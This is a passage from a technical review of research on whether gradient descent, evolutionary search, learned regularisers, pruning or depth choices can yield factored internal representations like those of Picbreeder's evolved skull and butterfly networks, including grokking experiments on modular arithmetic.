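| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | none | 9 and 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | none | 25 and 75 | none |
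| Skull | 0 | 74 | none | 23 and 57 | none |

The figures for the second time are averages over successful runs. NEAT and CPPNs had already produced every one of these pictures, so both can produce them. The scoring formula also worked when the task was easy enough. When the correct wiring for the simple pattern was given and only its five weights had to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

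Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target image. Roughly the first seven generations in the eye's original evolution look nothing like an eye, so a formula that rewards resemblance would have discarded them, and a more accurate formula would have discarded them faster. A target also rewards any mutation that corrects a small area of the picture. Each correction adds a bit of network, so the final network is an accumulation of separate fixes, much as Kumar and colleagues describe the skull that gradient descent produced.

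These results count strongly against the idea that an evolutionary algorithm alone is enough. They are weaker evidence about tangled representations, because Woolley and Stanley measured network size and did not plot hidden neurons or sweep weights. The sizes also seem to depend more on the runs than on the pictures. The ten failed skull networks they print average 20.5 nodes and 26.4 connections, almost exactly the size of the successful crescents and less than half the connections of the original skull. The extra structure in the crescents may therefore come from how NEAT behaves in long runs with these settings, rather than from drawing crescents piecemeal.

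The failures should also be interpreted carefully, because finding one particular picture is much harder than finding some interesting picture, whatever the networks look like inside. Picbreeder's users only needed to find something they liked, and thousands of pictures other than the skull would have done.

### Goals that change and connections that cost

Having no target is an extreme case of a moving target. Biologists had already studied moving targets to explain why many biological networks are modular. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon found that modular networks evolve when the goal keeps changing but each new goal combines the same sub-problems. For example, a network might first have to detect objects on the left *and* the right, then an object on the left *or* the right. They concluded that such changes lead a population to a region where good solutions to all the goals lie close together.

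Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) analysed the effect mathematically in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*. A simple example shows how it can arise. Suppose a network with two weights, p and q, outputs px₁ + qx₂. In the first environment the input is (1, 1) and the output should be 1, so every pair with p + q = 1 is correct. In the second the input is (1, −1) and the output should again be 1, which requires p − q = 1. Only p = 1 and q = 0 satisfies both, and that solution ignores x₂. A constant goal would have allowed a line of solutions, nearly all of which mix the two inputs.

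This example does not depend on evolution. Suppose gradient descent has settled on p = q = 0.5 in the first environment. If the goal then changes, training raises p and lowers q equally until p = 1 and q = 0. The changing goals supply the information that selects the modular solution, and any method that learns from them can use that information.

The effect is also less dependable than the example suggests. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that it appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some kinds of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations with alternating targets in which modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters. Picbreeder's goals also didn't change by neatly recombining a set of shared sub-problems, though a user who moved from an egg to a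 teapot did keep the outline.

A fixed goal can produce modular networks too, if connections have a cost. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks to report whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. They selected networks only for correct answers in half of the experiments, and sometimes also for shorter total wiring in the other half. After 25,000 generations, the standard modularity score was 0.18 without the cost and 0.42 with it. The left and right pixels fed separate modules in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the others.

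The networks with fewer connections also adapted faster. When the task changed from detecting whether both sides contained an object to detecting whether either side did, they typically needed 3 generations to solve it perfectly, while the others needed 65. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, which extends this work, notes that the advantage may come partly or even wholly from the small number of connections rather than their arrangement.

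So separate parts can evolve without open-ended search, but that doesn't make these networks unified. All eight pixels arrive at once, so a network without shared weights needs one detector for the left half and another for the right, and it stores twice whatever the two kinds of object have in common. The task rewards factoring but gives the network no chance to reuse a detector. A CPPN can apply the same neurons to both sides because it handles one pixel at a time.

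### Symmetry before the skull

Kumar and colleagues discuss one explanation at greatest length, the order in which features appear. The skull evolved over 74 generations, and its early ancestors include shapes that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36. A face-like pattern with eyes and a mouth came next, before anything looked like a skull. The butterfly's ancestors also became symmetrical early.

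On this account, later features build on earlier ones. A mutation downstream of a symmetrical neuron can add two matching eyes at once. Gradient descent, by contrast, shapes both halves of the skull at the same time from the start. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network trained this way would have to reconcile the two halves later, which is probably difficult, if it is possible at all.

*The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (Huizinga, Stanley and Clune, 2017; journal version 2018), which introduced weight sweeps, gives direct evidence of such inheritance. Huizinga and colleagues used NEAT's serial numbers to follow a single connection through the generations. In a picture called Doorknob, one connection controlled the keyhole. In a descendant 61 generations later, it controlled the size of an object lit by a spotlight, and 35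 generations after that, the size and shape of a standing man. A neuron that drew a rough face also persisted through several lineages of very different faces.

But an early discovery can be lost later. NEAT can connect the x coordinate directly to any later neuron, and one such connection is enough to break the symmetry. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, when simulated evolution has a constant goal, even an initially modular network quickly becomes less modular, because it gains connections that raise its score. The order of discovery can therefore explain how symmetry got into the skull network, but something else must have kept it there, most likely users who kept choosing symmetrical pictures.

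The evidence for the order argument also comes mostly from picking successful cases and tracing their ancestry backwards. A fairer test would take many published pictures, group them by whether their ancestors became symmetrical early or late, and compare the networks in the two groups. The surviving Picbreeder data include enough ancestry to do this.

### Starting small

Picbreeder's first networks had one hidden neuron and five connections, so they could draw little besides simple patterns. Kumar and colleagues think this probably helped users find basic organising principles early. But starting small and growing doesn't guarantee a compact network. Woolley and Stanley's networks also started small, but they were evolved towards a target, and those that successfully produced the crescent had about three times as many nodes as the original.

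Huizinga and colleagues separated growth from selection more directly, in 9,585 Picbreeder networks. Ten times for each network, they took its nearest published ancestor, or a minimal starting network if it had none, and added neurons and connections at random until it reached the same size. The real networks were only slightly more modular than these random ones, with a median difference of 0.0039. Clune and colleagues' penalty on connections made a difference of 0.24 on the same kind of modularity score.

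Random growth produced nearly as much modularity as growth under human selection. But the comparison starts from each picture's nearest published ancestor, so it usually covers a single session and leaves out most of the picture's history. Small gains could add up over many sessions. Modularity is also only a rough measure of whether a network has separate controls, and some networks with low scores had good controls.

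The finished wiring seems to matter somewhat more. As described earlier, Do and colleagues used gradient descent to train an evolved network with its sparse wiring kept in place, and the resulting neurons were partly orderly. But that experiment started with the final wiring, so it does not test whether growing the wiring step by step adds anything.

### Random changes to the weights

When a Picbreeder network reproduced, each of its weights had some chance of changing by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. These mutations act on individual weights, whereas a step of gradient descent usually changes all of them. Selection should therefore favour networks in which changes to single weights look good, and features should come to correspond to single weights. This could explain why one weight opens the skull's mouth. It does less to explain why the network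 has a separate control for the mouth at all, since that control could equally work through a combination of weights.

One could test this by evolving pictures with mutations that move many weights together in random directions, but there appears to be no such experiment. The evolved skull stayed symmetrical when Kumar and colleagues changed its network's weights along random directions, so at least that part of its organisation doesn't depend on looking at single weights.

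The type of mutation can also affect whether networks become sparse and modular. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply a weight by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. Multiplying a weight of 0.01 by 1.5 gives 0.015, so weights near zero tend to stay there and the network becomes sparse. When the goals were modular, only multiplication led to modular networks. Picbreeder's mutations add, so this mechanism can't explain its networks. NEAT still gets sparse wiring, because it leaves most connections out until a mutation creates them.

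Random mutation doesn't even guarantee that evolution behaves differently from gradient descent. One common kind of evolutionary algorithm, called an evolution strategy, makes n copies of a network with weights w and adds a random vector σεᵢ to each. It scores every copy by F, which here is minus the training error, and then moves w towards the copies that scored well:

w ← w + (α/nσ) Σᵢ F(w + σεᵢ) εᵢ

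The constant α sets the step size. If σ is small, the score of a copy is approximately

F(w + σεᵢ) ≈ F(w) + σ εᵢ·∇F(w)

The first term is the same for all copies and cancels on average, because the random vectors point equally often in opposite directions. The second term averages to α∇F(w) if the components of εᵢ are independent with variance 1. Since F is minus the error, the average step is −α∇L(w), which is gradient descent. There is no evident reason to expect such an algorithm to find a better-organised skull than gradient descent would.

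With larger mutations the two methods separate. The evolution strategy then lowers the average error of all the copies, which is roughly

L(w) + (σ²/2) × (the curvature of L, summed over the weights)

Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley made this point in their 2018 paper *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. The strategy favors weights that tolerate random changes. This tolerance alone need not lead to sharing, though it seems similar to the robustness of the Picbreeder skull. In the example of learning |x|, the network that stores the slope twice and the network that stores it once both have a summed curvature of 10, so the curvature term does not favor either.

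NEAT is much further from gradient descent. It changes the network's wiring, makes large mutations, and keeps selected offspring instead of averaging over all of them. Picbreeder also had no fixed score, so there was no gradient to follow.

### Offspring that vary well

A network is evolvable if its random offspring are often useful. Huizinga and colleagues studied a form of evolvability that biologists call canalization, in which mutations easily change some traits, or some combinations of traits, and rarely change others. For example, leg length varies a lot between people, but one person's legs are nearly always about equally long.

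Huizinga and colleagues labelled what each connection does in 13 networks by sweeping its weight from −3 to 3 and describing the effect. They chose one network that had caught their attention and the 12 from which users had branched most often. In all 13, some connections controlled features that a person might want to adjust. In Spotlight Casting Shadow, separate connections changed the size of the object, the size of its shadow and the position of the spotlight, while others enlarged the object and its shadow together. The labels are subjective, but online workers who didn't know the hypothesis gave similar ones for Spotlight Casting Shadow, the only network checked this way.

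Users never saw the networks, but Huizinga and colleagues suggest that they selected for controls indirectly, by choosing interesting changes. Someone breeding an image of a doorknob is more likely to pick an offspring with a larger keyhole than one with a few stray pixels, so networks that often produce coordinated changes get chosen more often. Selection towards a fixed picture instead favours changes to a few pixels, since these are the easiest way to improve the score.

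This implies that networks with better controls should have more descendants. Huizinga and colleagues had no automatic measure of canalization, so they measured modularity and hierarchy (the degree to which a few neurons influence many others) instead. They compared both with the number of published pictures that users bred directly from each network. Across 9,585 networks, the correlations were 0.026 for modularity and 0.037 for hierarchy. Both are statistically significant, but each property accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in the number of offspring. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because pictures on the site's front page attracted more breeders regardless of their networks.

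Open-ended search doesn't guarantee good controls. A picture called Dolphin came from the same website and algorithm as the skull. It has a recognisable eye, snout and head, with water behind them, but most of the connections in its network affect all of these together. Its descendants were generally poor, as the evolvability explanation would predict, though one picture is weak evidence.

### Human taste and its replacement

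People find symmetrical and otherwise regular things beautiful, and Kumar and colleagues suspect that this led users to choose fundamental regularities early. Taste can explain symmetry fairly easily, but it explains separate controls less well, because users can't tell from a still picture whether the skull can wink and, at most, see a winking skull among its offspring.

If human taste is essential to producing factored networks, replacing the human users should make the networks less factored. Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models as the users, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, a model received 100 pictures from a shared archive and either branched from one or started from scratch. It then bred pictures for 20 generations and published one result. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and Earle and colleagues repeated each condition six times.

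They compared the resulting archives with the 9,758 pictures that people had published, whose order of publication is known. In the standard condition, the models scored 0.087 for how well their archives covered 1,824 everyday objects, compared with 0.089 for people and 0.080 for random choice. The models scored 0.614 for visual variety, hardly better than random choice (0.612) and well below people (0.681). The models kept returning to the same parents. Giving them up to 1,000 different personalities raised the variety score to 0.665, but 10–20% of the pictures were then noisy patterns that nobody could interpret.

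One run produced a skull, so Earle and colleagues could repeat the weight sweeps. They added amounts from −1 to 1 to each weight and displayed the weights that changed the most pixels. Most of the altered pictures still looked like skulls, and the changes were fairly smooth, but none of the displayed weights opened a mouth or closed an eye. For that reason, Sakana AI calls this skull less cleanly disentangled than the human-bred one, though it also calls it less fractured than the gradient-trained one.

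The first half of that verdict is well supported for this one network, because the weights shown are the ones that change the picture most. The second half is less certain, because a wink changes few pixels and a display of the largest changes could easily leave it out. There was also no matching network trained by gradient descent to draw this skull, which is cruder than the original. Earle and colleagues mention this difference, as well as the one between NEAT and a network with fixed wiring.

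The experiment suggests that human users are less important than they might have been. The skull came from runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model whose archives were full of abstract noise, so robust networks don't seem to require especially refined selection. But the models' taste may be partly human, and although they had no target picture, they were instructed to evolve images "that resemble familiar real-world objects". Such a loose goal is evidently compatible with a fairly robust network. Woolley and Stanley tested a far stricter goal, which specified every pixel.

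### Leading gradient descent through the skull's ancestors

Every comparison so far changes several things at once. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether an unconventional kind of gradient descent could follow a path like Picbreeder's, and no one appears to have published an attempt to do this with the skull.

The closest attempt is a small experiment with colours in a LessWrong post called *side quests in curriculum learning and regularization*. The network learned the six primary and secondary colours first, then all the hues, then differences in brightness and saturation. A regulariser held the first six colours in place once they had settled, so that an orderly colour wheel would form early and survive. This partly worked, but the colours ended up out of order in about a quarter of the runs.

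For the skull, the experiment would train a network to draw the earliest ancestor's picture, then train the same weights on each later ancestor in turn, up to generation 74. A second network would see the same pictures in random order, and a third would see only the skull for the same total number of steps. Each version should be run twice, once with the full layered architecture from the start and once with a network that starts small and gains neurons during training. Without the small version, a failure would be hard to interpret, because a large network with random weights might learn a tangled representation of even the simple first ancestor and keep it through later training.

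If the ordered sequence produced a factored skull network and the shuffled one didn't, the order of discovery would be the main cause, and evolution would have mattered mainly for finding that order. If only the growing networks came out factored, whatever the sequence, starting small would be the better explanation. If all the networks were tangled, the missing ingredient might be many generations of users choosing among mutated offspring, which gradient descent would still lack.

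## Can a modified gradient descent find factored representations?

Gradient descent lowers whatever loss the researcher chooses, and an ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs. One could keep gradient descent but add a regulariser that penalises disorderly activity inside the network, or change the network's depth or wiring to make training more likely to end in an orderly solution. Researchers tried both on Picbreeder's pictures in 2026.

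### Penalising activity that doesn't compress

The hidden neurons of the evolved butterfly network show simple, symmetrical patterns, and simple patterns are easy to compress. Sheppard and colleagues therefore add a penalty for activity that is hard to compress. Alongside the main network, they train an autoencoder that passes the main network's activity through a narrow layer, called the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. The worse the reconstruction, the higher the main network's loss. They call the autoencoder a unified factored organizer (UFO).

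In the version that compresses one neuron at a time, a training step on the butterfly works like this:

1. Run the main network on all 65,536 pixels and list each hidden neuron's values. The list for one neuron, r, is the neuron's picture written out as numbers.
2. Shift and scale each list so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.
3. Feed each list to the autoencoder, together with the neuron's layer and activation function, to get a reconstruction r̂.
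4. Compute L_aux, the squared difference between r and r̂, averaged over all pixels and neurons.
5. Change the main network's weights to lower L_task + λ(t)·L_aux, where L_task is the error in the picture's colours and λ(t) is the strength of the penalty at step t. The autoencoder's weights stay fixed.
6. Change the autoencoder's weights so that it rebuilds the lists better. The main network's weights stay fixed.

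Without step 2, the main network could halve its activity and double the weights that follow, which would cut the squared error to a quarter without making any pattern more regular.

A row of four pixels illustrates the effect of the penalty. Suppose the skull's left eye covers the second pixel and its right eye the third, and the autoencoder is linear with a single number in its bottleneck. If most neurons show both eyes, (0, 1, 1, 0), the autoencoder learns to rebuild multiples of the normalised pattern, (−1, 1, 1, −1). A neuron that shows only the left eye, (0, 1, 0, 0), becomes roughly (−0.58, 1.73, −0.58, −0.58) after normalisation. The closest reconstruction is (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −0.58), so all the error is in the two eye pixels. Training reduces this error by lowering the neuron's value at the left eye and raising it at the right, which makes the neuron more symmetrical.

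But the penalty favours symmetry in this example only because most neurons were already symmetrical. If most had shown just the left eye, the autoencoder would have learned that pattern. And with two numbers in the bottleneck, it could store the left and right eyes as separate patterns and rebuild both kinds of neuron perfectly. A network that stores the shape of an eye twice would then incur no penalty, so compressible activity does not guarantee a unified representation.

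### Warm-up and selective updates

A strong penalty at the start can prevent the main network from learning its task at all. In the butterfly experiment, λ(t) is therefore zero for the first 1,000 steps, rises steadily until step 5,000 and then stays constant. Even at full strength, the penalty is only one term in the loss, so the main network can keep a pattern that the autoencoder rebuilds badly if that pattern reduces the picture's error enough. A narrow layer inside the main network would not allow such exceptions.

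The autoencoder's updates also need care, because squared error gives large mistakes so much weight. An error of 2 counts 400 times as much as an error of 0.1. An autoencoder trained on all the activity would therefore adapt mostly to the least regular parts, and once it could rebuild them, the main network would no longer be under pressure to change them. To prevent this, Sheppard and colleagues train the autoencoder in step 6 on only the best-rebuilt quarter of the pixels for each neuron in the butterfly network. All the pixels still count in step 5, so the main network has to change. However, the autoencoder may settle on patterns that happened to form early, whether or not they are good.

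Compressing whole neurons becomes impractical for large tasks, because the autoencoder needs an input for every example the network could receive. The autoencoder for the butterfly already has about 17 million weights, far more than the network it regularises. Sheppard and colleagues therefore also test an across-neuron version, which compresses the activity of all the neurons in a layer on one example at a time. The autoencoder's size then depends only on the layer's width. If a layer's activity is a table with a row for each pixel and a column for each neuron, the within-neuron version compresses columns and the across-neuron version compresses rows.

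### The butterfly with and without the penalty

With both versions, the butterfly networks' hidden neurons are more often symmetrical than those of a network trained in the ordinary way, and some clearly show main features of the butterfly. The ordinary network also has a few symmetrical neurons, and Sheppard and colleagues think the autoencoder may detect such first signs of symmetry and strengthen them.

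The results vary with the random starting weights, however, and the highlighted networks are successful examples. With an unlucky start or poorly chosen settings, the penalty can give a network worse representations or make it draw the butterfly badly. Even the successful networks draw the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary network does.

The within-neuron version also produced many nearly identical neurons. The two-number bottleneck probably encourages this, since it lets the autoencoder rebuild only a small family of patterns. Copies also appear in the layered form of the evolved network, but there they only carry a pattern to a later layer. If the copies in the regularised network compute the same pattern separately, the network is regular but not unified.

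In the across-neuron version, many neurons show the butterfly's main shape. This is a good sign for symmetry, but it doesn't show whether the network can change one part of the butterfly without changing the rest. Sheppard and colleagues report only pictures of neurons for these networks, with no weight sweeps. They also don't test the apple, which would be the better picture for judging separate controls.

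### Faster grokking on a clock with 97 positions

For a numerical test, Sheppard and colleagues used grokking. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide on a clock with 97 positions, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is one step past a full turn. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and every 1,000 steps they checked whether it could solve at least 99% of the other half.

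They applied the penalty either to the neurons or to the attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier symbol when it processes the current one. They ran each setting eight times, changing the random weights and the order of the training problems but keeping the same split between training and test problems. The median run needed 98,000 steps to generalise with weight decay alone, and 1,255,000 with neither weight decay nor an autoencoder. The table gives the median number of steps with an autoencoder.

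| What the autoencoder compresses | Selective updates | Updates on all activity | Fixed random weights | Selective updates, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron over many problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | 79,000 | 92,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| One attention weight over many problems | 8,000 | 38,000 | 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 11,000 (6 of 8 runs) |
| A layer's neurons on one problem | 31,000 | 59,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
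| A layer's attention weights on one problem | 13,000 | 41,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |

All eight runs succeeded where the table doesn't give a number. The limit was 150,000 steps with weight decay and 4 million without it.

The best setting was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone, and with weight decay off, it was 114 times as fast as no regularisation. But that setting compresses single attention weights. The setting closest to the original idea, which compresses the pattern of a single neuron, only halved the time with weight decay and mostly failed without it.

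### How much of the speed-up comes from learned regularity?

The autoencoders with fixed random weights are the most informative control because they never learn what regular activity looks like. When the autoencoder compressed a layer's neurons, fixed random weights cut the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000, and learning lowered it only slightly more, to 31,000. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that even a random bottleneck may push the transformer to process all problems in a few shared ways, and so towards one common procedure. Learning matters more for attention weights. When the autoencoder compressed those of a whole layer, learning reduced the median from 33,000 to 13,000. For single attention weights, the fixed autoencoder nearly always prevented grokking within the limit.

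In every setting, updating the autoencoder on all activity worked less well than updating it selectively, and in both across-neuron settings it worked worse than not updating it at all. This supports the idea that an autoencoder can adapt to disorder instead of reducing it. However, Sheppard and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters by trial and error for the selective versions, and the controls used the same penalty strength and autoencoder design. The controls might have done better with hyperparameters tuned for them.

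The measured speed-up also depends on the baselines. The researchers chose the strength of weight decay partly because it reliably delayed generalisation to around 100,000 steps, which makes a speed-up easy to measure. Stronger weight decay might have shortened the delay by itself. Without weight decay, the delay was more than a million steps, but some of that may come from the rounding problem that Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues identified, which can be fixed without changing the network's representations.

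The speed-ups are also measured in training steps, not computation. The autoencoder for single attention weights has about 2.4 million weights, roughly six times as many as the transformer, so 12 times fewer steps doesn't mean 12 times less computation. The version that compresses a layer's attention weights together adds little computation per step, because its autoencoder has fewer than 500 weights. It was still more than seven times as fast as weight decay alone, and all eight of its runs succeeded even without weight decay.

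Faster grokking is good evidence that the penalty helps a network find a general method sooner. It is weaker evidence about factoring, because the successful runs with weight decay alone also reached at least 99% accuracy, and their finished circuits may be just as orderly. The transformers' activity became easier to compress, but the penalty rewards compressibility. A more direct test would be to take the finished networks apart, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition, and check whether those trained with an organizer contain fewer duplicated procedures.

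### Limiting the number of dimensions

A simpler penalty on activity can also shorten the delay. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, uses no second network. The method finds the directions in which a layer's activity varies most, as PCA does, and penalises the variance that lies outside the leading d* directions:

L_dim = μ_{d*+1} + μ_{d*+2} + … + μ_d

Here μ₁ is the variance along the leading direction, μ₂ along the next, and so on down to μ_d. A layer with variances of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 and a d* of 2 would have a penalty of 1.5. The best linear autoencoder with d* numbers in its bottleneck would have essentially the same error, so the two methods are closely related.

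Kazanskii tested the penalty on modular addition, using 30% of the problems for training. With the best settings, an MLP generalised after about 7,000 steps on average, compared with 362,000 without the penalty. Sheppard and colleagues reported a much smaller gain in transformers, about a factor of two. Training went fastest when the penalty began between steps 2,000 and 4,000. Starting earlier made training slower and less reliable, which fits the reason for warming up the organizer's penalty.

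In every run the number of effective dimensions dropped before the network generalised, and Kazanskii suggests that the drop helps cause generalisation. The drop can't be sufficient, though, because without the penalty the deepest layer lost half its effective dimensions after 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but the network didn't generalise until between 250,000 and 500,000 steps. Unlike the organizer, the penalty has no normalising step, so a network can also lower it by simply shrinking its activity. Limits on the size of weights or activity are known to speed up grokking by themselves, so the number of dimensions may not explain the whole gain.

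A linear penalty can also overstate how complicated a curved pattern is. The positions on a clock face vary in two directions, but a single number, the angle, specifies each one. The addition circuit that Nanda and colleagues found uses five such circles, so it takes up ten directions. Kazanskii found that leaving 16 to 64 directions free worked well, while leaving 8 or fewer made grokking slower and less predictable. This would make sense if those networks also need around ten. A nonlinear autoencoder can follow a curve, so its bottleneck can be much narrower without ruling out such a solution.

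However, like a bias towards low rank, the dimension penalty neither separates mixed controls nor removes exact copies of a neuron.

### Other penalties on activity and wiring

The idea of compressing a network's activity during training predates the organizer. Sheppard and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Bhalodia and colleagues as the closest to their across-neuron version. Like theirs, it trains a nonlinear autoencoder together with the main network, but it applies the autoencoder to only one or two layers and doesn't leave out the worst reconstructions. In a 2025 variant, Lai and Heimersheim trained a small transformer together with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activity from a few features chosen out of a large set. They wanted a network that was easier to interpret, though its loss also improved slightly. Sparse features can help people interpret a representation, but they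 don't show whether the network computes the same thing several times.

According to Sheppard and colleagues, Kevin Xu's thesis on total variation aims to both explain and improve the representations of picture-drawing networks. A penalty on total variation would discourage fine, alternating patterns, but it would not encourage a network to reuse one representation of an eye on both sides.

Other methods penalize connections. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes each connection by the size of its weight times its length. The method also swaps the positions of neurons when that shortens the wiring. On small tasks, the networks separated into modules visible in a diagram. Clune and colleagues had obtained a similar effect using evolution with a penalty on connections, so the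 penalty seems to matter more than the search method.

This penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, whereas weight decay adds up their squares, so the two affect duplicate neurons differently. In the example of learning |x|, suppose all connections have the same length. One shared neuron that supplies the whole slope has a penalty of at least 1 + 1 = 2. Two shared neurons that each supply half the slope need four weights of about 0.71, which gives a higher total penalty of 2.83. Weight decay gives the same total in both cases.

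But a penalty on the size of the weights can also trap a network that has already learned the two halves of the V separately. If a shared neuron supplies a part c of the slope and separate neurons supply the rest on each side, the lowest cost for a perfect fit is

2√c + 4√(1 − c)

This equals 4 when everything is separate and 2 when everything is shared. In between, it first rises to 4.47 at c = 0.2 and drops below 4 only after c passes 0.64. Gradient descent with small steps won't get past that rise. Under weight decay the penalty falls steadily, as 4 − 2c, so the shared neuron can take over gradually. So although this penalty is better than weight decay at removing exact copies, it is worse at merging separate halves.

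### Pruning neurons that resemble each other

Do and colleagues leave the loss unchanged and remove parts of the network. Their method, similarity-based pruning, starts with a trained MLP and compares the pictures of the neurons in each layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two patterns with the same shape and 0 for two that don't overlap. If the similarity between a neuron and its closest match in the layer is above a threshold, they delete one of the two at random. They then train the remaining network further and repeat the process. Two rounds reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 1,404 and then to 343.

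The pruned network's hidden neurons show clearer shapes and are often symmetrical about the vertical axis. It also has a higher compositional score, which is the share of weights that can change without making the object unrecognisable. With Adam, the pruned networks scored 0.05 for the skull and 0.07 for both the butterfly and the apple, whereas networks pruned by three standard methods scored 0. With the best optimiser, the scores reached 0.18 for the skull, 0.28 for the butterfly and 0.24 for the apple. The evolved networks appear to score much higher, at 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57 respectively.

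Despite its name, the method can remove neurons that aren't duplicates, because the threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. The skull network's size implies about 22 neurons per layer, which puts the threshold at roughly 0.05. Two neurons with very little in common can exceed that. Deleting one neuron from nearly every pair halves a layer, and halving every layer leaves about a quarter of the weights. This matches both rounds, which left 26% and then 24% of them.

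Much of the benefit might therefore come from making the network narrow. Do and colleagues argue that which connections remain matters more than how many remain, and the zero scores of the other pruning methods support this. One of those methods, LLM-Pruner, also removes whole structures instead of single weights. But the comparisons don't include a network that loses a random half of its neurons in each round, or one that is equally narrow from the start. These controls would show whether the similarity between neurons affects the result.

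Cosine similarity also fails to detect when a network encodes the shape of an eye twice, because the neurons for the left and right eyes hardly overlap. Pruning might still lead the network to use one encoding for both eyes, by leaving too few neurons for two.

### Finding the right depth

The improvement depends heavily on depth. Do and colleagues varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction and pruned each network the same way. For every picture, the score peaked at one depth, and that depth differed between pictures. The skull network scored highest with 12 layers, and with 11 or 13 the orderly patterns disappeared from its hidden neurons.

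Twelve is also the number of layers below the output in the layered form of the evolved skull network. Perhaps the picture breaks down most naturally into 12 steps, but it is hard to see why one more layer should ruin the result, since a layer can pass patterns on unchanged. The peaks appear for three pictures and with different optimisers, so they are probably not just due to chance.

Do and colleagues' theory doesn't explain a peak at 12. In their theory, the best depth for a picture made of P reusable parts is log₂(P + 1), rounded up. A best depth of 12 would imply at least 2,048 parts, and the theory would require layers of at least 4,096 neurons to hold them. The actual network has about 22 neurons per layer before pruning and only 343 weights after it.

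For new images, they estimate the best depth from how well the image compresses as a PNG file. Images that compress poorly tend to need more layers. The estimate has a margin of six layers either way, which is wide if one layer too many is enough to destroy the order. In practice, someone has to train networks at many depths and keep the best. This resembles a small evolutionary search over depths, in which gradient descent trains each network and an AI model scores it.

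The approach works to some extent on pictures that nobody evolved. Do and colleagues found symmetrical features in networks that draw a car or a cat, and changing single weights altered these pictures in meaningful ways. The results were only partial for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, and weaker for a real butterfly against a detailed background.

### Do better optimisers give more orderly networks?

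The optimiser accounts for the difference between the lowest and highest scores after similarity-based pruning. With the same architecture and pruning method, the skull's score rose from 0.05 with Adam to 0.12 with Muon and 0.18 with a more exact version of Muon, which repeats Muon's rescaling calculation 20 times per update instead of 5.

The scores rose as the training error fell, and Do and colleagues conclude that better solutions to the training task are also more compositional. But a lower error also means a clearer picture of the skull, and a vision-language model may still recognise a clear skull after a weight change that would make a blurry one unrecognisable. Some of the gain in score may therefore reflect picture quality. To separate compositionality from picture quality, one could stop the Muon run when its error matches Adam's and compare the networks then.

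Even if the explanation is right for pruned networks, it doesn't extend to networks in general, because the dense skull network that Kumar and colleagues trained reproduces the picture almost perfectly but its representation is still tangled.

### Two attempts to retrain the evolved wiring

Do and colleagues retrained a network with the evolved wiring and got partly orderly neurons, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't even get a network with the skull's original wiring to reproduce the picture.

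If the weights of 0 and 1 that record the wiring stayed fixed during training, the layered network that Do and colleagues used had the same adjustable weights as the original network and could produce exactly the same images. Layering alone would then not explain why the two experiments had different outcomes.

The starting weights might matter. The usual method makes them smaller when a neuron has more inputs. If the layered network counts the roughly 22 neurons in the previous layer as inputs, its starting weights are typically around 0.2. In the original wiring, a neuron with three connections would get weights of around 0.6. With sines and Gaussians, smaller weights give smoother patterns at the start, which may make it easier to avoid bad local minima. Do and colleagues say that the result depends on the right settings.

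The experiments also had different criteria for success. Kumar and colleagues asked whether the network could draw the skull, while Do and colleagues looked mainly at how orderly its hidden neurons were. A network trapped in a local minimum could still have orderly hidden neurons.

The order may come largely from the wiring, for instance if x reaches the later layers only through a Gaussian neuron that has no other input. Gradient descent then doesn't have to discover left-right symmetry, because evolution has already built it in. So the experiment shows that gradient descent can preserve an evolved structure to some extent, but it provides little evidence about whether gradient descent could have found that structure.

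### Is open-ended search still necessary?

Kumar and colleagues suggested that well-factored representations might require open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom made that suggestion, now think a learned regulariser may be enough to guide gradient descent along a better path. Their butterfly networks were trained on a fixed target from the first step, and no one selected among variants, yet many of the neurons became symmetrical. The pruned car and cat networks also had fixed targets. Open-ended search is therefore not necessary for a network to develop symmetrical internal features.

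Some of these successes borrow from evolution. The regularised butterfly networks use the layered architecture and mix of activation functions from Picbreeder, and the retrained skull network uses evolved wiring. But the transformer that learned division is standard, and nobody evolved a network for the cat.

Separate controls, such as a weight that opens the mouth or one that closes one eye, are a harder test. No one has shown that a skull network trained with an organizer has them. Open-ended search doesn't guarantee them either, and none appeared among the weights displayed for the skull in Sakana AI's experiment.

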